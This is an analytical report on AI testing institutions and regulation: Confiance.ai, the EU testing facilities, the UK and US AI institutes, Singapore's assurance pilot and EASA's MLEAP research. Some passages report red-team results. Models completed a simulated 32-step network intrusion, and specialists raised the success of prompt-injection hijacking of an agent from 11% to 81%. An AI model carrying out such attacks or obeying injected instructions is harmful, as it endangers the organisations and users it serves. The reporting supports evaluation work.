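An independent laboratory could test the Confiance.ai method by planting one known fault in each of 20 AI components and giving copies to two groups of engineers, one using the method and the other its normal practice. If the first group found 16 faults and the second found 15, the method's 130 guidelines would have added very little, but a result of 18 to nine would give a manufacturer good reason to pay for training.

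The association has responded partly by opening its work to outsiders. Anyone can inspect the tools, and its members include certification companies. It also runs public competitions on industrial problems. In one, a large European car manufacturer supplied data on weld quality, and researchers sent in more than a thousand entries over a few months. The leading trust score rose from 30 to 85.

This is a large improvement, but the company sponsoring a competition chooses which qualities to measure and how to combine the scores. As with TrojAI's fidelity measure, a buyer would need to see each score separately.

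With so many entries, luck also affects the ranking. Suppose 1,000 programs each classify 90% of welds correctly in the long run, and the organisers test them on 1,000 pictures. If the programs' errors are independent, the best would probably score about 93% by chance. Luck of this size could decide the winner, though it could not produce a rise from 30 to 85. TrojAI's evaluators kept a holdout set to detect a related problem, in which teams gradually fit their programs to the test. The welding competition measured the entrants' models, so a high score is not evidence that the Confiance.ai method helps engineers build better ones.

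Independent labels could provide a stronger check. Euro Security reported an agreement between the Confiance.ai partners and a German consortium led by the technology organisation VDE, with members including Bosch, Siemens and the testing company TÜV SÜD. The two sides hoped to create a French-German label for responsible AI. The successor body later planned to contribute to a European labelling scheme through a group called the AI Trust Alliance. The label would answer the objection only if someone other than the method's developers decided which systems earn it and was free to conclude that following the method is not enough.

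### Guidelines for narrow models in a general-purpose world

Most of Confiance.ai's published use cases involve a model with one task, such as finding a bad weld or counting bottles. Companies now also want to use general-purpose models, which can answer questions on almost any subject, and agents, which plan their own steps and operate other software. It is unclear how much of a method written for single-task models applies to these newer systems.

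Some practitioners see more continuity with older automation than this objection suggests. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found four ways organisations establish trust. One is to keep measuring outcomes and correct the system when they are poor. A practitioner responsible for crew-planning software said that older automation also had to be trustworthy, and that the important thing was to keep measuring the outcome. Another thought that generative AI made familiar problems such as security and maintainability worse but did not create an entirely new kind of problem.

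That approach depends on how quickly the outcome is known. The crew planner found AI most valuable for responding to disruption in real time, where staff can see within seconds whether a suggestion worked, and least valuable for monthly plans, where it can take weeks. Waiting for bad outcomes is not an acceptable way to learn about an aircraft landing system, however quickly they arrive.

Parts of the French method should transfer better than others. Consider a maintenance assistant that answers technicians' questions about an engine:

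- Domain specification still applies, but it is harder to enforce. The company can limit the assistant to one engine, yet a technician may ask about another.
- The data step is incomplete, because the company can check the manuals it adds but probably cannot inspect what the model's developer used for training.
- Evaluation changes most. A weld is sound or faulty, but a repair instruction can be correct, correct but incomplete, or dangerous only for a certain version of the part.
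- Monitoring transfers fairly well if technicians record which answers they had to correct.

Agents pose an additional problem because one mistake can affect every later step. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reviews the use of agents in power systems, vehicles, computing and communications. It argues that aviation and car engineering matured only when they had graded levels of assurance, with stricter requirements where failure would be worse. These levels let companies reuse evidence across products. The paper considers agents to be at the start of that process and calls for checks against real incidents as well as benchmark tests.

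The French partners recognised the gap before their programme ended. In 2024 they listed generative AI, cybersecurity, and combining machine learning with other techniques as subjects for new research. ActuIA describes a plan to work on generative AI for managing technical knowledge, a use similar to the maintenance example. According to the association's 2026 profile, b2match's *European Trustworthy AI Association*, it updates the guidelines and tools with research partners to cover new techniques such as generative AI.

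In its 2025 summary, the association compares its task to that of Sisyphus, because each new AI technique creates new uses and new questions about trust. It accepts that more research is necessary, and at that point it was still preparing the next version of the method. A manufacturer can use the current guidelines for an AI system that inspects welds, but for an agent that is allowed to stop the welding line or order new parts, it would have to add its own tests and strictly limit what the agent can do.

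## Standing test facilities and government institutes

A manufacturer that has to add its own tests needs somewhere to run them, and few small companies can afford a mock operating theatre or a spare production line. Governments keep testing capacity available in two ways. The EU pays existing laboratories and hospitals to test companies' products at a discount, while the UK and the US employ their own specialists to test the most capable AI models. In both cases, the staff and equipment can remain available for later tests as long as funding continues.

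### The EU's four facilities

The European Commission and the member states jointly fund four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, with budgets of €40–60 million each and over €220 million in all.

| Facility | What companies can test | Planned EU share |
|---|---|---|
| TEF-Health | AI and robots for health care | €30 million |
| AI-MATTERS | AI and robots for manufacturing | €30 million |
| agrifoodTEF | AI and robots for farming and food | €30 million |
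| CitCom.ai | AI for cities, including energy and transport | €20 million |

The EU pays half the costs. The other half comes mainly from national or regional governments, although participants can also use their own money. TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, which reproduces the Commission's answers to applicants, explains that each facility is a network of sites called nodes. A typical node receives about €5 million from the EU over the whole project and the same amount from national sources.

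The grants can pay for staff, software and robots, but not buildings. The Commission wanted to upgrade laboratories and hospitals that already had relevant equipment and expertise, so most of them should still exist when the grants end, even if the network closes.

The facilities accept products at TRL 6 to 8, which already work in a laboratory and need testing in realistic conditions. At that stage, a small company may have a promising product but no hospital willing to try it.

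### One company's route through the health facility

TEF-Health has 52 partners and runs from January 2023 to 31 December 2027. Its call for small and medium-sized companies sets out the route to a discounted service:

1. The company registers and declares that it is based and owned in the EU or the wider European Economic Area, that it is small enough to qualify, and that its product has reached at least TRL 6. It must also declare that it has not received more than €300,000 in state aid over the previous three financial years.
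2. Experts score the application, which should take about 45 working days.
3. TEF-Health shows every eligible application and its score to the laboratories and hospitals, which choose the companies they want to work with. There is no pass mark.
4. The company receives a quotation, signs a contract and has the work done at a reduced price.

The scoring favours products that the facility can help bring to market. According to TEF-Health, 25 of the 100 points depend on whether its catalogue meets the company's needs, 20 on whether the product can move up the TRL scale afterwards, and 10 on whether the product addresses an unmet medical need. No points depend on how much harm the product could do if it failed, so a risky diagnostic tool has no priority over a harmless one.

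LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory, charges €3,000 to €6,000 for a robustness evaluation and €6,000 to €12,000 for a cybersecurity evaluation. LNE takes the discount directly off the price, so the company doesn't have to pay in full and claim the discount back. The discount counts as state aid, so a company that paid €1,000 for a €6,000 evaluation would use up €5,000 of its €300,000 limit.

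These prices also limit how thorough a test can be. RISE, a Swedish research institute in the same network, charges up to €130 an hour for some of its testing. At that rate, €6,000 buys about 46 hours, or little more than a week of one specialist's time. That may be enough time to run standard attacks and alterations, but probably not to design an adaptive attack.

Median Technologies, a French company with about 230 employees, was the first to receive a TEF-Health service. It makes eyonis, software that searches medical images for signs of cancer. According to TEF-Health's *Success story*, LNE provided the service, which Median wanted in order to check the software's quality and prepare for European regulation of AI.

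LNE first read Median's documents, including the design, the risk analysis and the plan for evaluating the software. It noted missing information, then questioned the developers in meetings similar to a certification audit. The questions came from requirements LNE had published in 2021 for certifying how companies develop AI. LNE then wrote a report on the strengths and weaknesses of Median's process.

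LNE did not test the software on any scans as part of this service. Median could learn from the report that its evaluation plan had a gap, but not how many tumours the software would miss on a different scanner.

One product in the range, eyonis LCS, has since reached the market. It finds small growths in lung scans and classifies how suspicious they look. The FDA (2026), the US regulator of medical devices, cleared it for sale in a letter dated 6 February 2026. HLTH's *Median Technologies’ eyonis® LCS Receives CE Marking Following FDA Clearance* (2026) reports that GMED, a French certification body, approved it for Europe in July. Neither announcement mentions LNE's report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the report affected the approvals.

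### What a report is worth to a regulator

In Europe, a company that wants to sell a medical device of this class needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to check such products. The Commission told the facilities that they should not replace certification bodies. A test report can therefore support an application, but the notified body must still make its own decision.

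**Example – reading a test report (invented figures)**

A laboratory might report that a program found 480 of 500 lung growths in ordinary scans, and 450 after the laboratory added noise typical of older scanners. A notified body can use these results if it knows which version of the program the laboratory tested, which hospitals supplied the scans, and who chose them. If the company chose the scans, or has retrained the program since, the results may be a poor guide to how the product will perform with patients.

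A bigger problem is that companies can choose which reports to submit. They keep the rights to their results, which encourages them to bring unfinished products for testing but also allows a company to commission three tests, submit the best one and keep the other two private. A regulator could prevent this by asking for the results of every test the company has commissioned, or by agreeing the test plan before testing begins.

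The facilities can also support regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under an authority's supervision. A report from a sandbox should be more useful because the regulator can influence the questions and see the failures.

GMED and LNE belong to the same group, according to TEF-Health. One helped Median improve its process, and the other later approved one of its products. This may be proper if the two work independently, but an outsider would want to know how they keep their work separate.

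In other cases, the service is mainly help with regulation. XOresearch makes CardioAI, software that interprets electrocardiograms. A notified body had found deficiencies in the company's application, and auditors had found faults in its quality management. The Portuguese institute IPN helped the company correct both, and TEF-Health's *CardioAI Pilot for ECG Analysis and CE Certification* credits this help with moving the product from TRL 7 to 8. At a July webinar (European Commission, 2026), IPN reported that CardioAI now had European approval and a certificate for its quality management. The work helped the company but produced no new measurement of how reliably the software interprets electrocardiograms.

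### How much companies use the facilities

TEF-Health's *Impact* reports that by August 2026 the health network had signed contracts to provide 158 services to 100 organisations. Of the 98 organisations whose size it had recorded, 95% were small or medium-sized companies. Products advanced by an average of 0.9 of a technology readiness level (TRL) per service.

Use has clearly grown. According to Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, partners at a project meeting in October 2024 could report only that a first call had given several companies access to 40 Portuguese services. The TRL gain is harder to interpret, because companies declare their own starting level and an application scores better if the product is likely to move up. In addition, the scale measures maturity, so a product can advance a level without becoming more robust.

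The network offers 346 services in its public catalogue, more than twice as many as it has contracted. Many have little to do with testing AI. The price list includes DNA sequencing, business planning and operating theatre hire. Politecnico di Milano's *TEF-Health launches its AI services catalogue for healthcare* reports 16 services from that university, 11 of them consultancy. TEF-Health does not break down its 158 contracts by type, so it is unclear how many include robustness tests.

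If TEF-Health has spent its €60 million at an even rate, it had used about €44 million by the end of August 2026, or roughly €280,000 per contract. This overstates the cost of a service, because the money also paid for equipment, shared data and the online platform, which later customers can use. Even so, demand would have to rise a lot before fees could replace the grant. A node with €10 million over five years spends about €2 million a year. To earn that from robustness evaluations at €6,000 each, it would have to sell about 333 a year, more than twice the number of contracts the whole network has signed since it began. Some services bring in far more, and a node would need less once it had finished buying equipment, but routine robustness testing looks unlikely to cover a node's costs.

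AI-MATTERS, the manufacturing facility, publishes less about its use. Reply, a technology company that promotes it, says the facility offers more than 250 services. The Danish Technological Institute, in *AI-MATTERS*, divides these into desk studies, tests that end in a certification or suitability report, and experiments tailored to one customer.

Robotizr, which makes software for programming industrial robots, bought a service in which FBK, an Italian research institute, used formal verification. FBK's *AI for manufacturing* (2026) says this produced a validated platform that can prevent operating errors, but it doesn't state which properties FBK proved or under what assumptions. A factory would need to know both before relying on the proof to run robots near its workers.

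In July 2026, the Spanish partners were still promoting their services in the project's final phase. AFM Cluster's *AI-MATTERS enters the final stage of the project* (2026) reports that this promotion had led them to deliver more services, but gives no numbers.

### Energy: three projects still under construction

The original four sectors included energy only as part of city services. The EU has since funded three projects through its research programme to develop an energy facility. The topic text, CORDIS's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) for the energy sector*, suggests studying how electricity grids respond to shocks such as cyberattacks. Testers would use a digital twin, a detailed computer model of a local grid, because they can't cause a real blackout to test an AI controller.

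The three projects, listed on the Commission's Futurium website, are EnerTEF, AI-EFFECT and EnergyGuard. EnerTEF has five main sites and three smaller ones, according to Enlit, an energy-industry publisher. AI-EFFECT is preparing demonstrations in Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Germany. Fraunhofer FIT, one of the partners, says their subjects include grid congestion and the connection of small, scattered power sources. EnergyGuard is building its facility around MeluXina, a supercomputer in Luxembourg.

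EnerTEF aims to open to outside users by 2027, but SensorLab's *EnerTEF* gives October 2027 as the end of the project. Even if the facility opened on 1 January that year, it would have only ten months of funded use. Companies would have little time to apply, test a product and return with a corrected version, and the operators would learn little about what customers will pay.

### Testing for the authorities

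The four facilities work for companies that want to sell a product. In the EU, national market-surveillance authorities are responsible for testing products already on the market that they suspect of breaking the law, but few can expect to have their own specialists in attacking neural networks.

The AI Act requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which must also provide independent technical advice when authorities ask for it (European Commission, *Article 84*). Under the Act's original timetable, these requirements apply from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 84*).

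To prepare, the Commission offered €1.5 million for a pilot, in a call that closed in May 2024. Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* lists three main products:

- a tested set of procedures and tools for checking AI systems
- training material for the authorities
- recommendations for a permanent facility.

The pilot is also meant to test its approach on some real AI systems. Its budget is less than 1% of what the EU and member states are spending on the four facilities for companies. A pilot costs less than a full service, but the gap means companies can choose from hundreds of subsidised services before authorities have an established laboratory to check the results.

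National authorities may also not be ready to use a central laboratory, which can test a suspicious product only if someone in the country concerned obtains it and sends it in. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, including a single point of contact. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states.

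The Commission could ask the laboratories in the existing networks to do this work, since they already have the equipment. A laboratory that had helped a company prepare a product would have to refuse to investigate that product. In a small country with one suitable laboratory, that could mean sending the case abroad.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) decide what they want to know about a new model, then build and run the test themselves. The institute does not sell tests to companies. In 2023 the government set aside an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became AISI. By 2025 AISI reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU's four facilities together cost about €44 million a year if their budgets cover five years, but they spread the money over far more places and products.

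AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Developers grant access voluntarily, sometimes before release, and may supply a version without the usual safeguards. Testers can use that version to measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards.

Because access is voluntary, a developer can withdraw it, delay it, or allow too little time for a proper test. This gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines, even though it doesn't depend on them for money.

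### How a test becomes too easy

One of AISI's tests measures whether a model can carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network without human help. In March 2026, the institute reported that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had completed an average of 1.7 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same amount of computing. At that point, no model had finished the whole attack.

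In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the test in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer version succeeded in six of ten. About three months earlier, no model could complete it.

The change from three to six is weak evidence that the two versions differ in capability, because a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time if they were equally capable. The first complete run was more important because it showed that an AI model could carry out the whole attack.

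Long tests can become easy suddenly. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and success on one does not affect the next. The chance of finishing is then the chance of success on one step raised to the 32nd power.

| Success on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model that succeeds on 90% of steps looks almost harmless if testers count only complete attacks. At 98%, it would complete more than half of the attacks it attempts. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model that gets stuck can try another approach. But they show why testers should report the number of steps completed as well as the number of full successes. The rise from 1.7 to 9.8 steps gave some warning of further progress, while the number of complete attacks stayed at zero.

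Giving a model more computing power also makes a test easier. AISI found that allowing ten times as much could improve progress through the attack by up to 59%. Two laboratories could therefore get different results for the same model because one could afford longer attempts. Readers can compare results from different years only if testers report how much computing power they allowed along with the score.

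Once every strong model passes, the test can no longer rank them. A model with a true success rate of 90% would complete all ten attempts about 35% of the time, matching the perfect score of a model that almost never fails. Testers could run hundreds of attempts to separate the two, but a harder test would usually be more informative.

AISI's simulated network had no defenders who could notice the attack and respond, so the results don't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. Adding defenders would make the test harder and more realistic. It would also show whether a model could break into such a company, which is what a bank or an energy company is most likely to ask.

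The old test no longer distinguishes between the leading models, but it is still somewhat useful as a minimum check, much as an old attack is for a defence against adversarial examples. If a small, freely available model starts to pass it, many more people have access to the capability.

### The American centres

The US has a similar but smaller institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025, when the government gave more weight to national security and American competitiveness. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, but it can test publicly downloadable models without permission. In 2025 it downloaded models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and compared them with American ones on its own computers.

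Earlier work by the same institute shows what skilled staff can add to an existing test. In January 2025 it examined an AI agent's vulnerability to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The researchers started from a public set of simulated office tasks, and the strongest existing attack succeeded against the agent 11% of the time. They worked with red-teamers from the UK institute to design new attacks for that agent, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

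The agent and the tasks were the same in both cases. The agent resisted nearly nine in ten of the public test's attacks, but fewer than two in ten once the specialists had adapted them. An organisation that ran only the public test would therefore have overestimated the agent's resistance.

In December 2025 NIST also announced $20 million for two centres with MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. One is for manufacturing and the other for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. They are to develop and evaluate AI tools for these sectors, so their work is closer to practical use than CAISI's on general-purpose models. But a fixed investment does not by itself create a permanent test service. If the centres split the money equally and spent it evenly over four years, for example, each would have $2.5 million a year, enough for a modest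 specialist team but not for many full-scale industrial trials.

### Singapore: pairing testers with users

Singapore tried a much lighter arrangement. In its Global AI Assurance Pilot, launched in February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology authority matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. These organisations came from sectors including health care and finance. Each pair tested an application that was already in use or close to it, so the testers had to work with a real hospital's or bank's documents, rules and staff.

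The organisers published their findings in May, only about three months after the launch. They drew four main lessons:

- Deciding what to test is difficult, because the relevant risks depend on the application. A general safety score says little about whether a program has left an allergy out of a patient's summary.
- Suitable test data rarely exist, so testers and users often have to create them.
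- Testers should examine the stages inside an application as well as its final answers. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer, they need to know whether it found the wrong document or misread the right one.
- A language model can score large numbers of answers, but people have to check its judgement.

The third lesson is especially relevant to organisations that rely on test results from institutes such as AISI. For example, a bank could buy a model that had passed every government test and connect it to out-of-date documents, and the bank's application could then give customers the wrong interest rate.

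A pilot with 17 users cannot show how often such applications fail, and the organisations that volunteered may have been more careful than most. The pairs of testers and users did not all run the same test, so their results can't be ranked. The pilot was useful in practice because it showed what testers and users need from each other. In July 2025 Singapore turned it into a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers AI agents. This cost far less than building a national laboratory, but it depends on private firms to maintain testing skills between projects.

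### Keeping the people and replacing the tests

AISI's experience with its simulated attack supports the case for permanent staff. A one-year grant could have paid for the same 32-step simulation, but the team might have broken up before any model completed it. AISI still had its testers, computing and agreements with developers when scores began to rise. The American work on hijacking also supports this case, since most of the useful information came from people changing the test.

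Some physical equipment stays useful even longer. A mock operating theatre or a stretch of production line can serve for many years, because surgeons and welders don't change their methods with every new AI model. Engineers may need to revise their tests often, but they can keep the room, cameras and measuring instruments.

Staff are harder to keep because AI companies want the same specialists and can usually pay more than a government. If an institute started with 100 technical staff and lost a fifth of those remaining each year, about 33 of them would be left after five years. Their replacements would need written procedures, working software and records of earlier failures to learn what the first team knew.

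Permanent funding can also keep an outdated test in use. A laboratory with a published price list and regular customers has a reason to keep selling the same robustness evaluation after attackers have changed their methods. The work is predictable, staff know how to do it, and customers may prefer a test they expect to pass. A funder could counter this by reserving part of each laboratory's budget for new tests and requiring it to withdraw those that no longer find faults.

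Governments can also change an institute's purpose. The American institute was less than two years old when the government gave it its new name and priorities. It kept its technical skills, but an institute that depends on annual budgets and ministers' interests cannot promise a hospital or grid operator that it will still be testing the same risks in ten years.

The EU's facilities face a more immediate deadline. The Commission allowed free services only while the projects last, and required every consortium to plan how it would continue without EU money. At the July webinar, TEF-Health presented its €60 million budget with the words "To continue past 2027". TEF-Health's *About* schedules trials of a faster certification process for 2026 and 2027, then published standards and continued operation across Europe from 2028, but does not identify who will pay.

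LNE, the hospitals and the universities will probably stay open even if the network closes, but the shared catalogue, the matching service and the discounts are more vulnerable. Only 23 of the 158 contracted services crossed a national border, so the other 85% or so might continue through national laboratories. Small companies in countries without a suitable laboratory would lose the most if the network closed.

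Many of the other customers would still have a laboratory nearby but would lose the discount. Some will pay the full price because a notified body asks for evidence they cannot produce themselves. Companies that came mainly for the low price have no such reason to pay more. TEF-Health's figures do not yet show how many of its 100 customers are in each group.

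## Research commissioned by regulators

A regulator can commission the research behind its future rules. This involves it much earlier than certification bodies, which create demand for tests by asking for evidence about finished products. Because the regulator knows what evidence it will have to judge, it can ask for methods that produce it. If the research succeeds, the regulator can expect applicants to use these methods, which gives applicants a reason to pay for them.

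EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, commissioned a research project called MLEAP. EASA's project summary, *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*, lists a budget of €1,457,400 and a contract from May 2022 to May 2024. Horizon Europe funded the project, and the budget was about 3% of that of France's Confiance.ai. Airbus Protect, a risk-management company that Airbus owns, led the work. Its partners were LNE, the French measurement laboratory, and Numalis, a small company that sells software for analysing neural networks.

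### Learning assurance

Testing alone can't show that critical aviation software is reliable enough, so regulators also examine how the developer built it. Engineers break the requirements for the whole system down into smaller ones and show that each piece of code meets its own requirement. This is much harder for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from its training data and no line of its code corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a dent".

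EASA developed the idea of learning assurance, which extends rigorous assurance to the data and training used in machine learning, in two joint studies with Daedalean, an AI company. According to AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (2021), the findings contributed to EASA's first proposed guidance on machine learning.

Engineers often draw software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA adds steps for the part that learns, which turns the V into a W:

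1. Engineers set requirements for the AI component and its data.
2. They collect, prepare and check the data.
3. They train a model and verify it.
4. They convert the model into the version that will run on the aircraft's equipment, and verify that version too.
5. They check the data and the learning process again independently, then return to the usual tests of the whole system.

The guidance set objectives for these steps but did not explain how a company could meet some of the hardest ones. EASA designed MLEAP to find practical ways to meet them. EASA assigned its own specialists to follow each of the three technical tasks and wanted access to the models the researchers used. Manufacturers, authorities and standards bodies could question the plan at public events, the first of which had about 60 participants.

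Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, the executive summary of the final report, describe three aviation uses on which the team tried out methods:

- Speech recognition turns air traffic controllers' instructions into text. The target was a word error rate of 10%, regardless of noise, accent or speed of speech.
- Visual inspection finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The target was 95% accuracy.
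- ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Here, neural networks had to reproduce the advice stored in large lookup tables.

### Whether the data are complete and representative

Complete data cover all the conditions in which a component may operate, and representative data contain those conditions in realistic proportions. These aims can conflict. Suppose an airline has 10,000 photographs of aircraft panels, of which 20 show lightning damage. If that matches the real rate, the collection is representative, but 20 examples may be too few for a model to learn from. Adding 2,000 more would help the model learn but greatly overstate how common lightning damage is. Galibert and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable and expect developers to justify the balance they choose.

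The team identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, and reviewed over 80 publications and tools. The full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), lists the methods the team tried on the aviation data. These included entropy, which measures how varied the data are; neuron coverage, which measures how much of a network the data activate; and commercially available tools.

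None of the methods could separate even a few of the 15 or so factors, so an expert had to work out what each score meant. Most methods had some value, but those the team tried on numerical representations of speech gave no helpful results. Galibert and colleagues conclude that classification systems are reasonably well covered, but transcription systems much less so.

Collision avoidance data are easier to check than image data because the inputs are few and well defined, such as the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and the speed of both. If six such inputs could each take ten values, there would be a million combinations, and a computer could check whether the data include them all. An image of only 20 by 20 black or white pixels has more than 10¹²⁰ possible versions, so nobody can check image data this way.

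### Whether the model will work on unseen data

EASA's guidance asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation guarantees", meaning numerical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. MLEAP examined mathematical limits called generalisation bounds. A simple textbook bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is:

true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

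Here n is the number of independent training examples, and H is the number of different models that training could have produced. The larger H is, the more likely it is that one of those models fits the training data by luck.

If a model has 100 adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, and is trained on 100,000 examples, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most 10.5 percentage points above its training error. For a model with a million adjustable numbers, the same formula gives a limit of 1,053 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

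MLEAP tested more refined bounds and found a similar problem. On the aviation cases, the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for networks with many layers. Galibert and colleagues also warn that some bounds based on the size of a network's weights improve as performance on new data gets worse, so the model with the best bound could be a poor choice. The team tried two ways of correcting unbalanced training data for the collision-avoidance model, but neither clearly improved its performance on new data.

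A separate test set gives a much tighter limit. If a model gets 2% of 10,000 independent test examples wrong, its true error rate is at most about 3.2% with 95% confidence, however large the model is. As with the 3/n rule, this holds only if the test examples resemble real use, so the developer still has to show that they do.

The speech experiments show one way to check this. The team trained speech models further on Airbus recordings, then tested them on Airbus recordings and on an outside collection. A model that improves only on the Airbus recordings may have learned their particular accents or microphones. However, the outside collection is just over an hour long, compared with 150 hours from Airbus (EASA, 2024), so it can cover only a few accents and kinds of noise.

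A damage detector with 95% accuracy might miss only a few shallow dents or every lightning strike near a fuel tank, so Galibert and colleagues recommend studying how its errors are distributed, as well as using statistical tests and simulation. They also suggest conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that should include the right one at a stated rate. EASA's slides give the accuracy target as over 95% in one place and about 90% in another.

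### Whether the model is robust and stable

EASA separates two properties that international standards usually combine under the name of robustness. A stable model copes with small changes in ordinary inputs, while a robust one also copes with adverse conditions. MLEAP compared three groups of methods:

- Statistical methods measure performance on a sample of altered inputs. They are fairly simple to run, but no sample can cover all the possible changes to an image.
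- Formal methods, which rely on proofs, give stronger evidence but become difficult to use on large models.
- Empirical methods include field trials and expert judgement of a system's answers. They are practical but give less confidence, so Galibert and colleagues suggest them mainly for less critical uses.

One of the formal methods, abstract interpretation, tracks ranges of values through a network instead of single values. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, and a network makes two copies of it and subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But a simple tool that tracks each copy's range separately doesn't account for the copies being equal, so it calculates a range of −1 to 1.

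The tool's answer is safe because the true result lies within its range, but in a large network the ranges can grow too wide for the tool to prove anything useful. Tools that track how values are related give narrower ranges but need more computation.

Most of the proofs are also local. A tool might prove that no small change in brightness hides the dent in one photograph, but the engineers would need a new proof for the next. Proofs about all permitted inputs are possible only for some systems with few inputs.

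Galibert and colleagues recommend combining the three groups of methods. How much evidence an applicant needs will also depend on how people use the system. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, suggests that an organisation may not have to qualify a tool if someone fully and independently checks its output. A damage detector could therefore need little extra evidence if an inspector examines every panel anyway, but would need much more if an airline used it to decide which panels need no inspection.

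### From research to a proposed rule

EASA reports that it used MLEAP's preliminary results in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its guidance, which it published in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist people, while Level 2 systems can act automatically under human oversight.

The timing limits what those results could have contributed to the guidance. The interim report, published in May 2023, reviewed existing research, selected promising methods and described the aviation cases, but the team had not yet evaluated the methods on them. The final report, with the results of those experiments, came out two months after the guidance. EASA credits only the "first findings" with enriching the guidance and does not specify which passages they changed.

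EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the new rules, states that the work will build on the second issue of the guidance, but it doesn't mention MLEAP. When MLEAP's final report came out, EASA (2024) said that the findings would provide "crucial support" for the rulemaking, but this was a statement of intent.

EASA published the proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives its full title, which lists detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. The means of compliance are the most likely place for a method from MLEAP to appear, because they describe what EASA is prepared to accept as ways of meeting a requirement.

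The table compares the objectives behind MLEAP with the project's findings and with questions that EASA's 2026 paper suggests regulators ask.

| Subject | Objective in EASA's guidance | MLEAP's finding | Suggested question in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Verify the data throughout their preparation | No tool is sufficient alone; experts must interpret the results | How did the applicant select and label the data, and are they representative? |
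| Unseen data | Provide numerical guarantees | Bounds are useful for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones | How did the applicant verify that the model generalises? |
| Robustness | Verify and document performance in adverse conditions | Combine methods; most proofs are local | Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions? |

The 2026 questions cover the same subjects as MLEAP, but they are at least as close to the objectives EASA had designed the project around, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the research changed anything. A change in what EASA demands would be better evidence. For example, if the final rule accepted other evidence for deep networks instead of numerical bounds, MLEAP's inconclusive results would be a likely reason. In its 2026 question about unseen data, EASA does not ask for a bound, but it wrote the paper as an introduction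 for other regulators and may have left out the detail.

MLEAP could also influence the rules through an industry standard. EASA expected the findings to support its work with a joint European and American committee that is writing guidelines for machine learning in aircraft systems. The committee began in 2019 and by August 2025 had published a statement of concerns and a set of definitions, but not the guidelines, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

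### The consultation and the second proposal

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment on the proposal. That period would have ended in February 2026, but AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* gives March as the closing date, so EASA appears to have extended the deadline. As of September 2026, EASA had not published its responses, so it is unclear which objections it will accept.

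EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general requirements to specific fields such as aircraft design, air traffic management and pilot training. In September, AVweb still described this proposal as a future step. Until EASA finishes both stages, manufacturers can use MLEAP's methods to prepare applications but cannot be sure what evidence the final rules will require.

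MLEAP's recommended process is for models that learn from labelled examples and do not keep learning in use. According to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (Avionics and Testing Innovations), the November proposal also covers models that find patterns in unlabelled data, and EASA intends to add generative AI later.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its guidance. The draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. The three problems MLEAP studied will still matter for these systems, but many of MLEAP's methods may need new research. For example, a drone that learns by trial and error creates some of its own training data, so engineers cannot check all the data before training begins.

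### When the contractor sells the method

A regulator that hires companies to find methods may end up requiring what those companies sell. Numalis, which was responsible for MLEAP's work on robustness, sells Saimple, a tool that uses abstract interpretation. It also edits a series of international standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks. LNE sells evaluations of AI systems and certifies how companies develop them. Airbus supplied some of the models and data, and it makes aircraft that EASA must approve.

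The findings can still be correct despite these interests. Companies that build and test such systems know which methods are practical, and EASA would have struggled to find equally qualified contractors with nothing to sell. Some findings also do not help the contractors. Galibert and colleagues report that formal methods scale poorly and that few industrial tools are available, although a company in the consortium sells such a tool.

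EASA can protect itself further by specifying what applicants must show and letting them choose the method. For example, it could require them to verify a model's robustness in adverse conditions, which would favour no supplier. Requiring abstract interpretation would favour Numalis, and accepting only tests like those in MLEAP could do so indirectly.

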